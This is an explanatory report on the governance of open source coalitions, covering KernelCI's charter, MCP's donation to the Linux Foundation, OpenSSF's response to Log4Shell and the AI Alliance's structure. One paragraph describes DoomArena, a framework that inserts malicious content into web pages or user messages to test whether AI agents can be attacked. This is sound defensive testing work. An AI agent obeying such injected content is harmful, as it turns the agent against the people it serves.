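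The committee aims for consensus and votes only when it has to. It can make decisions at a meeting only if at least half its voting members attend. A vote at a meeting needs a majority of those present, while an electronic vote outside a meeting needs a majority of all members. If the committee cannot resolve a vote, any member may ask the Series Manager to help.

Contributors must comply with LF Projects' policies, including later amendments. LF Projects gives thirty days' notice of most changes, but amendments to its trademark policy or terms of use take effect on publication. The committee can write its own code of conduct, subject to the Series Manager's approval.

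The same part of the charter requires transparency. The output of all discussions, decisions and timelines "should be made open and easily visible to all", and participants should report any violation to LF Projects immediately. It makes no express exception for unfixed security flaws. The committee may set policies for reporting security issues, which presumably allow some temporary secrecy, but the charter does not explain how this power fits with the transparency requirement.

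Contributors keep their copyright and license their work to everyone. KernelCI uses the LGPL 2.1, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep it under the same terms. Projects without a licence of their own generally choose Apache 2.0, which is more permissive. Two-thirds of the entire committee must approve any exception to the project's licence.

Amending the charter also requires a two-thirds vote of the entire committee, and LF Projects must approve the amendment. Projects can easily introduce errors when they edit the standard text. In the latest version of KernelCI's charter, the voting clause refers to exceptions in sections 7.c and 8.a, but section 7.c does not exist and section 8.a concerns copyright. The intended exceptions are evidently the two-thirds rules, which are now in sections 8.c and 9.a.

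### Sign-off or signed agreement

KernelCI also requires a *developer certificate of origin* with every code contribution. This is a short statement that the contributor has the right to submit the code. Contributors accept it by adding a line with their name and email address to each change, which common programming tools can do automatically. The name need not be their legal name, but it must identify someone the project can contact if a problem arises. LF Energy's *Contribution Guidelines for hosted projects* traces the certificate to SCO's $1 billion lawsuit against IBM, after which Linux developers wanted a record of where their code came from.

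A contributor licence agreement (CLA) is a contract that a contributor or their employer signs before the contributor submits anything. Projects can use a program that blocks a contribution until it finds a signature.

| | Certificate of origin | Contributor licence agreement |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | With each change | Usually once, before the first contribution |
| Who gives it | The individual contributor | The contributor or an employer |
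| Main purpose | Confirms the right to submit the code | Sets copyright and patent terms |
| Patent licence | Only if the project's licence includes one | Can be written into the agreement |
| Later change of licence | Usually needs each copyright holder's consent | The agreement can permit it in advance |

The certificate is less of a burden on volunteers than a CLA, which is why LF Energy requires it. Its weakness is that an engineer may not have authority to license an employer's patents, even though KernelCI's charter treats a sign-off as binding both the "authorized contributor" and that person's employer. A CLA signed by a company officer gives more certainty. Patents are a particular concern for technical standards, because everyone who implements a standard has to follow the same text, and OASIS uses signed agreements for its Open Projects.

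### The directed fund

To join a fund, a company signs a participation agreement. *The Confidential Computing Consortium Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, from the Linux Foundation, is typical. It covers a group working on hardware that protects data during processing. Signing binds the company to pay its fees, which the foundation does not refund if the company resigns. The company must already belong to the Linux Foundation. It also accepts the fund's charter, including any later changes the board makes with the foundation's approval.

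The governing board sets the budget, establishes committees and oversees publicity. Each top-tier member appoints one representative, while members of the cheaper tier together elect a small number. The board may not commit more money than the fund has raised. For finance and administration, the foundation takes 9% of the first $1 million the fund receives each year and 6% of anything above that, so a fund that received $5 million in a year would pay $330,000.

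Each technical project follows its own charter, so the board does not direct the code, but its money still gives it influence. In the Confidential Computing Consortium, the board and a technical council jointly decide which projects enter the fund, and only representatives of top-tier members can vote on the council.

Other funds give the technical side more say. The Post-Quantum Cryptography Alliance supports work on encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The Linux Foundation's *The Post-Quantum Cryptography Alliance Directed Fund Participation Agreement* allows technical projects up to seven seats on the alliance's council and lets members of the projects' steering committees elect one representative to the governing board. A fund can give developers a formal voice in spending decisions, but only if its founders put that in the charter.

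### Powers the host keeps

The table sets out how these powers divide under KernelCI's technical charter and the Confidential Computing Consortium's fund charter.

| Matter | Project or fund | Host |
|---|---|---|
| Technical direction | The steering committee decides | Helps with a deadlock if a member asks |
| Technical charter | Two-thirds of the entire committee can amend it | Must approve the amendment |
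| Fund charter | Two-thirds of the entire board can amend it | Must approve the amendment |
| Spending | The board approves a budget | Holds the money and has final authority over its use |
| Name and logo | The project uses them under licence | Owns them |
| Policies | The committee or board can adopt some of its own | Writes the general policies and approves local ones |

These are mostly powers to refuse. The Linux Foundation can block a new charter, but neither document lets it write one and impose it on an existing project. Its authority over money goes further, because the fund's budget must fit the foundation's tax-exempt purpose as well as the members' aims. LF Projects can also refuse to do anything for a project that conflicts with its own tax status. The foundation promises founders that it "won't take over and reset" a project's technical direction.

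### The Model Context Protocol

That promise mattered to Anthropic, which gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the foundation on December 9, 2025. MCP is a common way for AI applications to connect to outside tools and data. By then, developers were downloading its software kits more than 97 million times a month. Competing products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude supported it, so Anthropic's rivals had good reason to care who controlled it.

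The Agentic AI Foundation became MCP's directed fund. Its governing board decides on investments, budgets, new members and new projects, according to Model Context Protocol (2025). The announcement also states that "little changes" for MCP, which keeps "full autonomy" over its technical direction and daily operations.

The governance page of Model Context Protocol (MCP) serves as its technical charter, and the project does not appear to have published a separate one. MCP has no steering committee of the usual kind. Maintainers look after particular parts of the project, such as a software development kit. Core maintainers decide on changes to the protocol and can overrule maintainers by majority vote. Lead maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove core maintainers. The page calls the lead maintainers' role "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a common term in open source.

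This structure predates the transfer. Soria Parra (2025) proposed it that July in *Model Context Protocol Governance*, naming himself and Justin Spahr-Summers, the protocol's co-inventor, as lead maintainers. The proposal assigned every role to an individual rather than an employer, partly to stop any one organisation from taking control of the project. On December 5, four days before the donation, his *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures* (2025) proposed rules for replacing a lead maintainer, which the project later adopted. The remaining lead maintainers choose the successor. If there are none, the core maintainers choose. Soria Parra considered an open election but rejected it because it could be slow and disruptive.

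Under Model Context Protocol's contributor ladder, a contributor can become a member after two to three months of activity, with either two sponsors from different organisations or one sponsor who is a core or lead maintainer. Only members can submit changes directly to the specification's repository. After at least six more months, a member can become a maintainer if the core maintainers approve. A majority of the existing core maintainers must nominate a new one, and the lead maintainers must approve, but the lead maintainers can also appoint someone directly.

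Core maintainers can remove maintainers, and lead maintainers can remove core maintainers. People in the lower roles who are inactive for long enough may move to emeritus status, which carries no powers. Lead maintainers serve for life. No rule expressly allows anyone to vote them out over a technical disagreement, but a general clause allows the project to revoke a role for misconduct or prolonged absence.

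Model Context Protocol acknowledged the need to "prevent organizational capture while welcoming participation from outside Anthropic" in the proposal that created its ladder. Requiring sponsors from different organisations helps prevent capture at the bottom of the ladder, but a candidate can avoid this requirement with the support of a single core maintainer. The project also doesn't limit how many core or lead maintainers one company may employ, whereas KernelCI allows each company only one vote.

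In April 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that Den Delimarsky, an Anthropic engineer, had joined Soria Parra as a lead maintainer. Spahr-Summers now has emeritus status. Both lead maintainers therefore come from Anthropic, which donated the protocol. The core maintainers include people from other companies, such as Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services, who joined at the same time.

The transfer made MCP legally a series of LF Projects, whose policies now apply to everyone who takes part in MCP. LF Projects must also approve changes to MCP's governance, which Soria Parra's December proposal did not require. Maintainers who learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw must immediately alert a core or lead maintainer, who then works with a Linux Foundation official responsible for compliance with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

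MCP's licence changed as well, from MIT to Apache 2.0. Both are permissive, but Apache 2.0 includes an express patent licence from contributors. The project needed contributors' consent to relicense its older code, because they had kept their copyright. Contributions from anyone who has not agreed remain under MIT. Debian, which distributes a Linux-based operating system, found that MCP's kit for the Ruby programming language does not mark which files fall under which licence, so Debian lists both licences for the whole kit.

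Anthropic's employees keep a strong position under the amended rules. Only lead maintainers can propose a change to MCP's governance, and two-thirds of the core maintainers must then approve it. There are currently eight core maintainers, including the lead maintainers, so a proposal needs six votes. The other core maintainers could not call a vote on abolishing the lead maintainers' veto, even if they all wanted to. The licence allows them to copy the code and develop it separately, but under the foundation's usual trademark terms they would need its permission to call the result MCP.

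## OpenSSF and the response to Log4Shell

Rival technology companies had used the Linux Foundation for urgent security work before most of the AI coalitions existed. In December 2021, Log4Shell, a flaw in a small piece of open source software, exposed companies and governments worldwide to attack. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), then sixteen months old, became the centre of the industry's response. In 2022 it published a plan with budgets and targets, so outsiders can compare what the companies promised with what they did.

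### The flaw

Log4j is a free tool that Java programs use to record events such as failed logins. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation. In July 2013 they accepted a feature, written by a user, that let Log4j look up information on other servers while writing a log entry. If an entry contained text in a certain format, Log4j would contact the address in that text and could run whatever code came back.

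Programs routinely log text that strangers supply. An attacker without a password could type an instruction into a login form, and a server that logged it with Log4j might download and run the attacker's program. US government analysts gave the flaw, known as Log4Shell, a severity score of 10, the highest possible.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government inquiry, describes how the Log4j flaw became public. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported it privately to Apache on November 24, 2021. Apache judged that Log4j had too many users for a practical embargo, an agreed period of secrecy while developers prepare a fix. Its volunteers worked in public, so anyone could see the proposed changes from November 29. On December 9, a Chinese security company posted a partly obscured image of a working attack on WeChat. Apache released its fix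 the next day, earlier than planned. The board suspected that someone had worked out the flaw from a public test version of the fix, but could not confirm it.

Finding the vulnerable copies was harder than fixing the code. Apache had no list of users, since anyone can download Log4j without registering. Developers had built it into thousands of other packages, and other developers had built those packages into their products. A company could therefore depend on Log4j without having chosen it, and ordinary scanning tools often missed it. One federal department reported spending 33,000 hours on its response.

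Attackers exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted, although the Cyber Safety Review Board cautioned that nobody had authoritative data. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. Nearly four years later, the flawed version still accounted for 13% of Log4j downloads, OpenSSF's Christopher Robinson told the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive.

The inquiry also concluded that a focused review by someone with the right experience could have caught the problem in 2013, but the volunteers did not have the resources for one.

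### The White House meeting and the $150 million plan

In December 2021, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan wrote to major software firms that open source was a "key national security concern" because it was widely used and maintained by volunteers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *White House Enlists Software Industry to Improve Open Source Security*. The US government then convened a meeting on January 13, 2022. Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM, Meta and Microsoft attended, as did Apache, the Linux Foundation and OpenSSF. The White House (2022) listed three topics: preventing flaws, finding and fixing them, and getting fixes to users faster. *Making open source software safer and more secure* describes Google's proposal for a marketplace to match company volunteers with the projects that most needed help.

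The Linux Foundation and OpenSSF convened the second summit themselves, on May 12. More than 90 executives from 37 companies attended, along with federal officials. The Linux Foundation (2022) announced a plan costing about $150 million over two years and initial pledges of more than $30 million from Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware.

Small teams of experts wrote OpenSSF's *The Open Source Software Security Mobilization Plan* (2022) in a few weeks. They budgeted $300,000 a year for each technical job, including overheads, and put the margin of error at perhaps 50% in either direction. The cost table comes to $68.4 million for the first year and $79.5 million for the second, or $147.9 million in all. It leaves out a one-off $10 million push on digital signatures that appears in the text, and the second year of work on software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list the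 components inside a product, because that work had no budget yet. By OpenSSF's figures, the full plan would have cost at least $158 million.

The table below compares the ten streams with what followed, drawing mainly on OpenSSF's *Secure Open Source Software Vision Brief 2023* (2023) and *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

| Work stream | Year 1 | Year 2 | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in secure development | $4.5M | $3.5M | Delivered: about 20,000 developers enrolled by August 2023, with nearly 20,000 course enrolments in 2025 |
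| Public risk dashboard for the top 10,000 components | $3.5M | $3.9M | Still a prototype in 2023, though a related tool, Scorecard, was checking over a million projects a week |
| Digital signatures on software releases | $13M | $4M | Delivered through Sigstore |
| Replacing code in languages prone to memory errors | $5.5M | $2M | Some rewrites funded, with mixed adoption |
| Incident response team | $2.75M | $3M | Renamed OSS-SIRT, and still a proposal in 2023 |
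| Scanning for unknown flaws | $15M | $11M | Partly delivered through Alpha-Omega |
| Outside audits of up to 200 projects a year | $11M | $42M | Audits on a much smaller scale |
| Sharing data to identify critical projects | $1.85M | $2.05M | Further research and automated scoring |
| SBOM tools and training | $3.2M | Not set | Some tools and guidance |
| Build systems and package repositories | $8.1M | $8.1M | Substantial improvements at several repositories |

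### What became of the main streams

OpenSSF received less money than the plan called for. Brian Behlendorf, who then ran OpenSSF, told TechTarget in *OpenSSF GM talks funding, legal software supply chain issues* (2023) that the companies had pledged $30 million but had not handed it over in cash. They expected OpenSSF to develop the projects and show that they worked first. Behlendorf compared the $150 million plan to an entrepreneur's first business plan, and blamed a slowing economy for making even existing funding uncertain. OpenSSF does not appear to have published its spending by stream, so it is hard to match later grants to the original budget.

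Audits were the largest item in the plan, and probably the one that shrank most. Outside experts were to review 50 critical projects in the first year and up to 200 a year after that. By August 2023, OpenSSF could name only a handful of completed audits. For 2025, it reports more than 60 "audits and engagements", which also include other kinds of help.

The incident response team was supposed to have 30 to 40 vetted experts who could join a project at short notice and work confidentially on a serious flaw. None of OpenSSF's ten working groups in 2025 was such a team. Akrites, which Alpha-Omega helped fund, later took up confidential vulnerability work.

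The work on package repositories was more successful. Repositories such as npm and PyPI distribute most of the open source packages developers use, so one change there can protect thousands of projects. PyPI began requiring two-factor login after seeing npm's experience. In 2025, npm, NuGet and Rust's repository added *trusted publishing*, which lets a project release software automatically without storing a long-lived password that an attacker could steal. OpenSSF worked with several repositories on these features.

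Rewriting old code proved harder. Languages such as C require programmers to manage memory by hand, and Google attributed 70% of serious flaws in its Chrome browser to memory-management mistakes. David Nalley of Amazon Web Services (AWS) told Cybersecurity Dive that many of the packages his company tried to rewrite in safer languages did not see significant adoption. Linux distributors objected that a new version of sudo, a basic administration tool, depended on too many other packages, so the team had to redo it.

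### SLSA and Sigstore

Two of OpenSSF's best-known projects, SLSA and Sigstore, already existed when the plan came out. They address tampering between the developer and the user.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of graded requirements for protecting software as it is built and distributed. Most projects use an automated service to turn source code into a finished package. An intruder who controls that service can insert malicious code without changing the source code. Under SLSA, the service produces a record of which source code and process it used, and users can check the package against that record. At the higher levels, the service must sign the record and make it harder to forge. OpenSSF released version 1.0 in April 2023, and npm adopted it. CoSAI has since applied SLSA to AI models.

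Sigstore provides the signatures. Developers traditionally had to keep a secret signing key safe for years, and many didn't bother to sign their releases. With Sigstore, a developer or build service proves its identity through an existing account and receives a certificate that expires within minutes. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log, where anyone can look for signatures the project didn't make.

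The plan's target was for 50 of the top 200 projects, and 1,000 of the top 10,000, to sign their software in compatible ways. By August 2023, Sigstore's log covered more than 17,000 projects, although OpenSSF did not report how many were in the top 10,000. The number of identities using the service each month rose from 5–6 million in January 2025 to 14–15 million that September. Google's Kaggle and Nvidia also use Sigstore to sign AI models.

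Neither tool would have prevented Log4Shell. Apache's volunteers had accepted the faulty feature through their normal process, so a signed copy of Log4j would have been just as dangerous. The SBOM stream more directly addressed the problem companies faced that December, because an accurate list of components would have shown them where to look for Log4j.

### Alpha-Omega and the March 2026 grants

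Alpha-Omega is the part of OpenSSF's work that most resembles a grant-maker. It predates the plan by three months. Google and Microsoft set it up in February 2022 with $5 million, according to Alpha-Omega's *Reports* page, and Amazon joined them later. By the time of OpenSSF's *Alpha-Omega 2023 Annual Report* (2024), it had become a directed fund, still backed by all three companies.

The "Alpha" side pays for security staff and better processes at important open source organisations, while "Omega" looks for flaws across thousands of projects at once. In 2024 Alpha-Omega gave out nearly $4.5 million and helped staff security teams at ten organisations, including the Python Software Foundation and the Rust Foundation, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). One contractor, OpenRefactory, analysed more than 9,000 packages that year and reported 75 bugs, 30 of them serious.

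Small grants can be productive. The FreeBSD operating system received $137,500 for two reviews. One of them, a code audit, found critical flaws in FreeBSD's software for running virtual machines. Some of these flaws could have let an attacker inside a virtual machine take over the host computer. Apache has also received support, and Alpha-Omega's *Quarterly Report Q3 2025* (2025) describes six Apache project committees testing a more secure way to release software.

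On March 17, 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. These seven funders belong to five corporate groups, because Microsoft owns GitHub and Google's parent owns DeepMind. AWS contributed $2.5 million. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage the grants, which total roughly twice what Alpha-Omega invested in 2025.

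The grants respond to a problem that the donors' products helped create. AI systems now find possible flaws much faster, and maintainers have to work out which reports are real and write the fixes. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, warned in the same announcement that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem". He thought OpenSSF's staff and projects could help maintainers sort through the reports. In October 2026, Alpha-Omega said that a project it supports at Drupal, a system for building websites, had handled 256 AI-assisted security advisories in five months.

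### Who runs OpenSSF

OpenSSF is also a directed fund, so paying members hold most of its board seats. Under the charter in its *Participation Agreement*, each Premier member has one seat and pays $250,000 a year as of 2026. General members pay $5,000 to $50,000, depending on headcount, and share one seat for every ten members, up to three seats. The board also includes the chair of the technical advisory council, a representative of the nonprofit members, and a person elected by technical contributors.

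Active contributors elect six of the council's nine voting members, and the board appoints the other three. The council sets the technical direction, approves new projects and recommends what to fund. The council and OpenSSF's staff revised the process for funding technical projects, and grants rose from $100,000 in 2024 to $663,248 in 2025.

The working groups are open to non-members too, and in 2025 more than 267 people from 112 organisations contributed.

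The charter limits companies under common ownership to two votes on the board and two voting seats on the council. In 2025, Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub had three people on each body. On the board, each company had a representative, and Zach Steindler, who worked for GitHub, held a third seat as the council's chair. Under the charter, his seat should have carried no vote, which would have left the council without a vote of its own on the board that approves its budget. One of the three council members may have been non-voting, or the board may have changed the rule, which it can do by simple majority with the Linux Foundation's approval.

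OpenSSF listed Google, Microsoft, AWS, Apple and Huawei among the companies represented on its 2025 board. Anthropic and OpenAI were not on the list, although both gave money the following March.

### Success or shortfall

People who consider the mobilization a success point to changes that lasted beyond the emergency. Jack Cable, who worked on open source security at the federal cybersecurity agency, told Cybersecurity Dive that "a lot of good work did happen". He said the agency's contacts helped the response to the 2024 XZ Utils attack, in which someone won the trust of an overworked maintainer and planted a backdoor in widely used software. Arnaud Le Hors of IBM, who sits on OpenSSF's technical council, saw more companies accepting responsibility for the open source code in their products. Nalley said that Amazon was investing more than it had just after Log4Shell.

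Aeva Black, who led the same agency's open source programme for two years, was more critical, saying the companies' commitments had "not materialized at the amount promised". After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, several of the companies moved developers from open source security to AI, including most of the Microsoft experts Black had worked with. Microsoft did not dispute the account but said it remained deeply involved, and Google said it continued to invest substantially. Black also said the government had not fulfilled an $11 million pledge from 2024. The agency lost most of its open source specialists under the Trump administration but says the subject is still a priority.

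The two accounts are mostly compatible. OpenSSF produced tools that large parts of the industry now use, but most of the funding proposed in 2022 never materialized. By March 2026, Alpha-Omega had made just over $20 million in grants in four years. The 2022 plan had proposed spending $148 million in two. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it leaves out OpenSSF's other spending and the companies' own engineers. In an informal poll before the May 2022 summit, OpenSSF's supporters put their existing spending on open source security at more than $110 million.

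Research gives modest support for spending more. DFRLab's *O$$ Security* (2024) compared popular packages' funding with their ratings on OpenSSF's Scorecard and found a moderate correlation between money and better security, though well-run projects may simply be better at attracting donors. Behlendorf argued in 2023 that paying individual developers mattered less than funding services such as audits. Many maintainers still lack both kinds of support. The creator of curl, a data transfer tool that much of the internet relies on, has complained of being overwhelmed by worthless AI-written submissions.

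### How far the precedent applies to AI

In some ways, the AI companies' position resembles that of the software companies in 2022. None of them gains much advantage from leaving a shared open source library insecure. A government invitation also gave competitors an obvious reason to meet. But Washington later withdrew, which shows that a coalition cannot count on the government to keep its members engaged.

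Log4Shell became public about two weeks after it was first reported. From then on, defenders benefited from publishing as much as possible, including the fix, lists of affected products and advice on blocking attacks. The same approach works for an ordinary flaw in AI software, but much less well if a laboratory discovers that its model can help someone make a biological weapon. Describing the method would help attackers, and there may be no fix to distribute.

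The mobilization plan also did not require any company to delay a product. It called for money, engineers and code, so companies could carry out nearly all of it without discussing subjects the Linux Foundation's antitrust policy prohibits. The main exception was the data-sharing stream. OpenSSF noted that software distributors often treat download and usage figures as a proprietary advantage, which made it hard to tell which projects were critical.

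Data sharing and the incident response team were the streams that depended most on proprietary or confidential information, which makes them the closest to frontier AI work. The team was still a proposal more than a year after the summit, and there is little public information about data sharing. Lack of money may explain this as well as secrecy does, and two examples are weak evidence. Still, OpenSSF's clearest successes were courses, specifications and tools that it could give to everyone.

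The companies could also reduce their efforts without breaking any OpenSSF rule, because membership does not oblige them to honour summit pledges or keep their engineers on a project. When Microsoft reassigned its experts, open source security progressed more slowly. An agreement to withhold a dangerous model could fail entirely if one developer stopped honouring it.

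## The AI Alliance and its two nonprofits

OpenSSF started inside the Linux Foundation and used its rules from the beginning. IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance with more than 50 other organisations on December 5, 2023, but it had no host and had not decided how to govern itself. Darío Gil, a senior vice president at IBM, said the members were still working out the details and might end up with an external nonprofit (Weiss, 2023, *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*). They had so far concentrated on recruiting members and agreeing on objectives.

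The founding members included the chip makers AMD and Intel, the model-sharing company Hugging Face, and universities such as Yale and Cornell. They shared an interest in open models, which anyone can download and adapt. *IBM, Meta form AI Alliance with broad group of companies, universities* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2023) pointed out that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were absent. Gil complained that discussion of AI had centred on "a very small number of institutions", but he didn't name them when Fortune asked which ones he meant.

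The Alliance therefore took a side in a commercial dispute from the start. It hosts joint projects, but it also campaigns for one way of developing AI. The Linux Foundation's funds, by contrast, are open to competitors, so companies that sell closed models and companies that release open ones can meet there on equal terms.

### A charity and a trade association

The AI Alliance (2025) announced on June 20, 2025, that it had incorporated as two nonprofits, after operating for about eighteen months. It had more than 180 member organisations by then. One nonprofit, a 501(c)(3) charity now called the AI Alliance Community, manages research, education and open source projects. The other is a 501(c)(6) trade association for advocacy, industry standards and best practices. The Alliance has used several names for the trade association, including the AI Alliance Innovation Association and the Open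 Source AI Association.

The split keeps most of the lobbying out of the charity, where the law limits it. A university or a donor can support the Alliance's research without paying for its lobbying, and companies can pay for lobbying through their dues.

One team runs the programmes, marketing and finances of both bodies. They also share fundraising targets, and a company that joins the Association automatically becomes a member of the Community. US tax law allows a charity to cooperate with a trade association in this way, but the charity must not subsidise the association's lobbying, so they need to divide staff time and shared costs carefully.

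Neither body seems to have had its tax status confirmed yet. The 2025 announcement called both "registered", but in autumn 2026 the footer of the AI Alliance's *Blogs* page still described their applications as pending with the Internal Revenue Service. Donors to the Community can deduct their gifts only if the agency approves its application. Starting a new organisation involves this wait, which a project can avoid by joining the Linux Foundation or OASIS.

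### Who runs the Alliance

IBM and Meta were each supposed to appoint a founding co-chair for both boards. IBM appointed Anthony Annunziata, its director of AI open innovation. The Alliance did not name Meta's representative in June 2025, and in spring 2026 its *Leadership* page still listed Meta's seat on each board as "To be announced".

| Date | Community board | Association board |
|---|---|---|
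| June 2025 | Annunziata (IBM) and an unnamed Meta representative as co-chairs; Greg Lindahl (Common Crawl), Jose Plehn (BrightQuery), Rebecca Weiss (MLCommons), an unnamed ETH Zurich representative | Annunziata and an unnamed Meta representative as co-chairs; Sean Hughes (ServiceNow), Christopher Nguyen (Aitomatic) |
| Mid-2026 | Annunziata, Lindahl, Nguyen, Plehn, Rebecca Weiss | Annunziata, Nguyen, Plehn |
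| Late 2026 | Yann LeCun (AMI Labs), Lindahl, Nguyen, Plehn, Rebecca Weiss | No names listed |

Meta's reserved seats were gone from the AI Alliance's list by the middle of the year. A later list named Annunziata as chairman of the Community and the Association's only director, but he does not appear on the newest version of the Alliance's *Leadership* page. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, is the Alliance's chief science advisor and is listed under the Community's board. He used to work at Meta and now chairs his own company.

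Neither IBM nor Meta, the two founding companies, has a listed seat on either board. The Alliance does not appear to have explained the changes, and the lists may be out of date. Both companies are still listed as members, and the Alliance's lead for Europe works from IBM's research laboratory in Zurich. The Association's empty board list matters more, because outsiders cannot tell who directs a body that lobbies the US government for its members.

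A programme steering committee also guides the Alliance's projects. In 2025 it had representatives from 20 member organisations in industry, government, universities and nonprofits.

### Membership and dues

According to the AI Alliance, only organisations can be members, but individuals can join working groups and contribute code. The Community charges no fee but expects each member to contribute staff time, software or other resources to at least one project or working group.

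The Association's dues depend mainly on a company's size. The AI Alliance has published these annual rates:

| Tier | Annual dues | Main benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor, by invitation | $75,000 | A seat on the programme steering committee, early review of research, a leading role in a working group |
| Large company, 1,000 or more staff | $50,000 | All working groups, early access to research |
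| Medium company, 100 to 999 staff | $15,000 | All working groups, early access to research |
| Small company, up to 99 staff | $1,250 | All working groups, early access to research |

Even the Anchor rate is less than a third of what a Premier member pays OpenSSF. The Association has since advertised Platinum, Gold, Silver and start-up tiers, apparently without publishing their prices. A Platinum member gets a seat on a policy steering committee, and Gold members can vote for that committee.

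According to the older table, Anchor members of the Association paid for a seat on the committee that oversees the AI Alliance's projects. This is awkward for the charity, because the Alliance promises on its GitHub page that its work benefits everyone, "not just those who can pay to have a seat at the table". Payment was evidently not the only way to get a seat, since many of the committee's 20 members in 2025 did not come from industry. The newer tiers largely fix the problem if the paid seats now concern only policy.

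The AI Alliance is more selective about its members than the Linux Foundation. According to its *Join our community* page, organisations can apply for membership only if invited, although the Association advertises open applications. The Alliance looks for members that share its values, commit resources, add diversity and increase its influence, according to its *What are the criteria for an organization to be considered for membership?* The Alliance expects applicants to show their commitment through open source contributions, open innovation and open standards.

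A company that sells only closed models could easily fail that test. The Alliance probably runs little antitrust risk by turning such a company away, because anyone can use its published tools. The risk would grow if members received something their competitors needed. "Early access to research" could qualify if the research were important enough and the delay for non-members long enough. The Linux Foundation's policy would require it to offer such material to non-members on reasonable terms.

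### Its own rules, and some borrowed ones

The Alliance links to its own Competition Law Guidelines and code of conduct at the foot of its website. The Linux Foundation's policy does not govern Alliance meetings, even when the same companies attend both organizations' meetings. The Alliance does not appear to have published a standard membership agreement like OpenSSF's.

The AI Alliance has two kinds of project. It owns and manages its Core projects, while a member organisation owns and manages each Supported project with specific help from the Alliance. Both kinds must work transparently, accept outside contributors and use permissive licences. The Alliance advertises this model as free of "inflexible requirements for IP transfer and rule by committee".

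The Linux Foundation, by contrast, makes a company assign its project's trademarks permanently. The Alliance's terms suit a company that wants help finding users without giving up control. For example, IBM remains the main developer of Context Forge, a Supported project that manages AI agents' connections to outside tools. A rival that builds on the project depends more on IBM's goodwill than it would under a neutral host. If the two companies fall out, the rival can copy the code, but IBM would keep the project's name.

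The core projects appear to share one owner rather than each having a separate series, as most new Linux Foundation projects do. If a working group wrongly labelled a company's model unsafe, as happened to a product in *Hydrolevel*, a successful claim could threaten all the core projects.

The Alliance uses standard open source documents for contributions. The AI Alliance's *AIA NAIRR Pilot*, a project connected with a US programme that gives researchers computing resources, requires Apache 2.0 for code and a Creative Commons licence for documentation. Contributors sign off their work with the developer certificate of origin, which Linux developers created. Data is licensed under CDLA-Permissive-2.0, which the Linux Foundation wrote, as The Living Library's *Linux Foundation unveils new permissive license for open data collaboration* describes. The Alliance uses the Linux Foundation's legal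 tools but has not adopted its governance.

A few projects do depend on another host. The AI Alliance supports NLIP, a protocol that lets AI agents communicate in ordinary language, and NLIP's developers are standardizing it through Ecma International, an established standards body. IBM's Docling, which turns PDFs and other documents into data for AI systems, belongs to a Linux Foundation umbrella group. The Alliance also builds tools around MCP, which the Agentic AI Foundation now hosts. An established host still seems to be the usual choice for a protocol that competitors must all implement.

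### Tools for testing AI applications

The AI Alliance began its member-led work with two groups, one on safety and trust tools and the other on policy advocacy.

One of the most substantial results is DoomArena, a framework for testing the security of AI agents. It sits between an agent and an existing simulated environment in which the agent browses websites, operates a computer or serves customers. The researcher decides which parts an attacker could control, such as a web page or the user's messages, then chooses an attack and defines what counts as success. During the test, DoomArena inserts the malicious content and records whether the attack works. Researchers can repeat the test with different defences and check how much each one reduces the agent's usefulness.

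The *AI Trust and Safety User Guide* is for beginners. Experts from different backgrounds introduce the main concepts, and the guide then recommends ways to meet an application's needs. Another project, *Testing Generative AI Applications*, is for business developers. Ordinary software tests rely on the same input always producing the same output, but a generative model may answer differently each time. The project adapts methods from AI evaluation so that developers can still check whether an application does its job. A related effort ranks safety concerns in healthcare, finance, education and law.

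It is hard to tell how widely people use these tools. In March 2026 the testing project's repository had six stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, while an Alliance tool for chatting with a website had 78. People can read a guide without starring its repository, so the low count is only a rough sign of modest interest.

All this work suits open publication. DoomArena can reuse attacks that researchers have already published, and nobody needs to disclose test results for an unreleased model. The tools mostly help organisations that build applications on existing models. They do not address whether a developer should release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or how rival developers could confidentially warn each other about such a model.

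### Project Tapestry

The Alliance may have to face that question itself. In April 2026 it launched Project Tapestry to build open models that countries and organisations can control for themselves. Stony Brook University's briefing invitation, *The Next Era of the AI Alliance*, describes the goal as "frontier-capable" open AI and puts the Alliance's membership at 205 organisations in 29 countries. The project completed its first technical milestone on September 1, and the Alliance publicised it at the end of that month in *Project Tapestry Gains Momentum for Sovereign AI During UN General Assembly Week* (2026).

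The Association is recruiting model builders, data providers and owners of computing infrastructure for a Tapestry consortium. They join through a separate letter of intent rather than a membership tier. Together, the two nonprofits hope to raise more than $100 million for open data, models and agents, and to secure 10,000 GPU-years of donated infrastructure (a GPU-year is one AI chip running for a year). An early milestone is weak evidence that Tapestry will produce a frontier model.

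Companies that pool chips to train a model have to discuss capacity, costs and schedules, which are sensitive subjects under antitrust law. They would have a better legal argument than companies that only exchanged that information, because a joint research or production venture can qualify for the NCRPA's protections. They would still need to limit the discussion to what the shared model requires.

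If Tapestry reaches the frontier, its members will also have to decide whether to publish the model's weights. If they do, they will not be able to recall downloaded copies or stop people from removing the safeguards.

### A lobby for open models?

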